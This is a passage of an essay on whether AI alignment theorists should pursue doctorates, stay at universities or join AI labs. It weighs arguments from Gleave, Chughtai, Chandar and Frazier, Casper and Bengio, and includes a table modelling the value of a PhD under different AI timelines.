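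However, even theorists who never want to train a model may soon want the labs' models as assistants. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas cite OpenAI's figure that for each day its median researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of another 3.1 days. OpenAI's researchers also use models that are months ahead of the public's. The 3.1-day figure covers a company that mostly does experiments and engineering, so it may not apply to proofs. But if Jacob Tsimerman is right that AI will soon be better at mathematics than mathematicians, getting models a few months early could become a good reason for a theorist to join a lab.

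The complaint that companies ignore academic papers is weaker for theory. Even the EA Forum post accepts that fundamental research supplies building blocks for later breakthroughs and that nobody should expect to use it immediately. Slow review hurts doctoral students, who need accepted papers to get their next job. But leaving solves only part of the problem, since lab researchers submit to the same conferences, and a theorist at a university can post a preprint while waiting. MIRI's leaders had a different objection, because they did not want to share most results at all.

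Isolation is a better reason to leave, since a doctoral student in alignment theory may well be the only one in the department. But theorists who leave may not find many colleagues either, since even ARC's team is tiny. A student can also look for company without quitting, by visiting other university groups or working from a shared office for safety researchers in a city such as Berkeley, Boston or London.

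### Gleave's defence of the doctorate

Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR AI, had already argued the opposite in a post called "More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD". He thinks the field is short of research leads, meaning people who can develop their own research agenda, tell which ideas are worth pursuing and supervise others. He believes a doctorate is usually the best way to become one.

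Gleave's argument is mostly about feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising and explain why. A student who proposes one idea a week therefore gets about 25 assessments in those six months. Eventually the student can predict what the mentor will think, and later has grounds to disagree. Gleave also says that three to five years of funding gives a student enough time to try at least two ambitious agendas.

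He thinks the alternatives usually teach this less well. Independent researchers have freedom but often no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Employees of labs and nonprofits get good at carrying out projects but often don't choose them. Daniel Ziegler, for example, joined OpenAI to help with other people's plans.

Gleave adds that working without a mentor does less harm in subjects where experiments give quick answers. In alignment theory, a proof can establish that a theorem is true, but it may take years to find out whether the theorem's definitions describe anything important about real AI systems. His argument is therefore stronger for theorists than for the experimenters who make up most of the field.

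Gleave observes that most research leads at the labs have doctorates, but universities may have admitted the people who were already most likely to succeed. He accepted in the discussion below his post that this selection effect might explain a lot. There are also exceptions. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree, and Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor helped write *Logical Induction* without a doctorate. *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* credits the degree itself with a deep understanding of one topic, which makes the next one easier to learn, and with practice in taking responsibility for a project, but this is one graduate's impression, with no comparison group.

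One critic replied to Gleave that many programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that without a capable and honest advisor almost any other job would be better preparation. Gleave answered that even without a great advisor, students learn to compare a result with a baseline, repeat their experiments and report how uncertain they are. He often finds these habits missing in safety research by people without this training. These are an experimenter's habits, though, and a theorist would need to learn others, such as writing complete proofs and knowing what earlier researchers have tried. An advisor who did not know the literature could hardly teach a student what has been tried.

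Gleave also concedes that most jobs in AI safety do not require a doctorate, and that engineers learn faster on a good team at a company. He says doctoral programs do little to teach students to judge whether a result would help with safety, and that many students' mental health suffers. He would choose an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit over a low-ranked program where nobody works on AI safety.

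He enjoyed his own doctorate at Berkeley, then left to run a nonprofit that benefits when universities train research leads. Someone could follow his advice exactly, write a thesis on alignment theory and join a lab right after graduating, which would leave universities with the thesis but without a new advisor for later students.

### Short timelines

Whether a long degree seems worthwhile depends partly on how soon people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. He says someone who expects transformative AI within that time should probably do something else, while someone who expects it in ten years would still have five years of better work afterwards.

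A participant in the same discussion thought a doctorate could plausibly triple the quality of a person's research. The table uses that figure, counting a year of work as 1 for someone who takes a job immediately and 3 for someone who has finished a doctorate. It counts research during the degree as 0, which is a harsh assumption. In the last two rows, transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already.

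| When transformative AI arrives | Job now | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in 5 years | 5 | 0 |
| Certainly in 10 years | 10 | 15 |
| Even chance within 5 years | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Even chance within 3 years | 4.3 | 4.1 |

In the third row, AI arrives before graduation half the time, and the degree is wasted. Otherwise, the graduate has another 7.2 years on average, each worth 3, for a total of 21.6, so the expected value is 10.8. Uncertainty about the date therefore strengthens the case for a doctorate, which is roughly the point of *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Forecasts of this kind are unreliable, so students should not plan as though they knew the year.

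The figures depend heavily on the assumption that a doctorate makes research three times as good. If it makes research only 50% better, taking the job is the better choice in all four rows. Nobody has measured the effect, and disagreement about it matters at least as much as disagreement about dates.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* also warns that AI is more likely to arrive soon if today's methods are enough to produce it, and that academics find it harder to work on the most advanced models. This mainly affects experimenters. Theorists have a different problem, because a theory is useful only if someone has time to turn it into a method. MIRI's leaders stopped funding their theory team partly for this reason. A theorist who expects AI very soon may therefore have a reason to give up theory, not just to leave a university.

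### Applying without committing

In late 2024, Bilal Chughtai made a more modest case in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. He addressed junior researchers who had finished a program such as MATS and had no firm plans. An application takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 per university. The degree would not start for almost a year, and by then the applicant might know more about AI and their other options. Chughtai had several good offers himself but said he might not accept any of them.

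He thinks doctoral students have more intellectual freedom than most employees and more security than people living on short grants. They can also leave if something better comes up, though he cautions that leaving may upset the advisor and harm other safety researchers. The effect on universities could be serious, even if each student has good reasons to go. A professor who loses two safety students to labs halfway through their degrees may well start to prefer applicants who want to study something else. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* nevertheless advises students to treat the degree as a trial and says that many more should quit.

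The same post contains one of the best arguments for staying. A student who cares about AI safety may take a doctoral place from someone who doesn't, whereas a safety organisation with a vacancy would have hired another safety researcher anyway. If so, a student who leaves reduces safety research at universities by more than they increase it at their new employer. The argument is weaker when a professor of alignment awards the place, because they would probably have admitted another student with the same interests. But there are few such professors, and in most mathematics or philosophy departments the place would go to someone working on another subject.

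A commenter objected to the post's general advice, arguing that for someone without a doctorate, doing one is the easiest way to get paid for research. The commenter then recommended their own doctoral program at Lancaster University.

### Independence from the labs

Chandar and Frazier worry less about individual careers than about society losing the expertise it needs to oversee what AI labs build. They write that expertise is concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that friends and colleagues have left their own universities for it. Both chose not to work at a lab, so they have a personal stake in the value of independence, but they also gave up whatever a lab would have paid them.

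Independent experts are useful to alignment theory mainly as judges. A company may one day argue that its system is safe because of a theorem, and someone outside the company will have to check whether the theorem's assumptions hold. That person need not be an academic. Most of the researchers who exposed the flaws in Collin Burns's probe worked at Google DeepMind. But DeepMind was not selling anything that depended on the probe, and employees might be less free to criticise their own lab's main product.

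Brad Carson, who told Tiku about the unpublished policy papers, compared AI companies to Exxon, which would not let its staff write whatever they liked about climate change. His group receives money from Anthropic and from employees of other AI companies, so he had little to gain from the comparison. The companies say their research helps the public, and Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that it produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. The dispute is mostly about research on economics and policy, where unfavorable findings can cost a company money. A company has less commercial reason to suppress a theorem about shutdown, although Soares worried that some theoretical work might help people build more powerful AI.

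Labs may also influence academics who never leave. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. He said that merely knowing companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. If he is right, a university can keep all its staff and still lose some of its independence. A student who hopes to join a lab has good reason to choose interpretability, which the labs hire for, over decision theory. This could explain why there are few conference papers on agent foundations, but so could the conferences' own preferences.

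Casper's evidence is his impression of one floor of one university. In May 2026 he announced that he would never work for a big technology company, after a friend on Capitol Hill told him that lawmakers preferred experts with ties to industry. The vow rules out some career options but makes him more credible as an independent expert. He would still accept a lab's money if it came through a third party, because federal funding for science has become uncertain. University theorists may soon have to decide whether to accept such money too, since OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project.

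### Whether labs use the research

The usual reply is that only a few companies train the most capable models, so safety research has to reach them to do any good. If no alignment researchers worked at these companies, nobody there could recognise a useful idea and apply it. Academics can show that a method works on a small model, but *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that someone with more computing power then has to like the result enough to try it on a large one.

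One argument for leaving is that AI labs can put research to use, and experimental work provides good evidence for this. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training AI systems from human judgments, and companies later used it to train their chatbots. But working at a lab does not guarantee that the lab will use the research. OpenAI had a prototype of Scott Aaronson's text watermark by late 2022 and still had not released it when he left in 2024.

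Theorists have less to gain from working at a lab. None of the theorems on logical induction, reflective oracles or the off switch seems to have changed how a company trains its models, usually because the theory assumes an idealised agent. A theorist at a lab might notice sooner which assumptions fail in practice. The lab might also give them more urgent work, as may have happened with Leike at DeepMind.

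Some researchers reject the argument for joining a lab because they think labs mainly produce more powerful AI and that safety staff help them do it. According to Fortune (2026), Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has found that many lab leaders share his concerns. But he says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do good only if they stay at the frontier, and that competition then pushes them to build ever more capable systems.

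### Bengio's appeal

In October 2026, Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and to those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers because he needed to believe that his work in deep learning was harmless. He now suspects that some people at the labs are making the same mistake.

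Bengio acknowledged "real reasons to continue" at a lab, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the claim that each company must win because the others would behave worse. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic. Coxon described an atmosphere of resignation in which people accept the race and focus on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

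Bengio's arguments apply most directly to people who help build or release models. They are weaker against a theorist whose lab publishes every proof, since even people who disapprove of the lab can use the proofs. But the theorist may still make the lab look more responsible than it is.

Bengio also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero (2025) announced at its launch that it was assembling its own team of researchers, away from commercial pressure. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is at least five times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round, which was open to universities. Bengio wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

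A researcher who accepts Bengio's invitation moves from a company to LawZero, a nonprofit, and universities gain nobody unless LawZero's staff also teach or supervise students. Bengio can still teach and supervise because he has kept his professorship.
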